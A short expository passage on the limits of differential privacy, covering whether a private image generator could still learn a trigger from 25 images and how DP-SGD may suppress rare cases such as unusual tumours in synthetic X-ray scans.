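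The group bound applies to a private generator as well as a classifier, so at a moderate $\epsilon$ it can't rule out that the generator learned a trigger from 25 images. In practice, clipping and noise might well suppress such a rare pattern, but they would also suppress rare patterns that the builder needs. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases in the data. In the X-ray system, the synthetic scans might leave out unusual tumours, and a model that replayed those scans could forget how to recognise such tumours.
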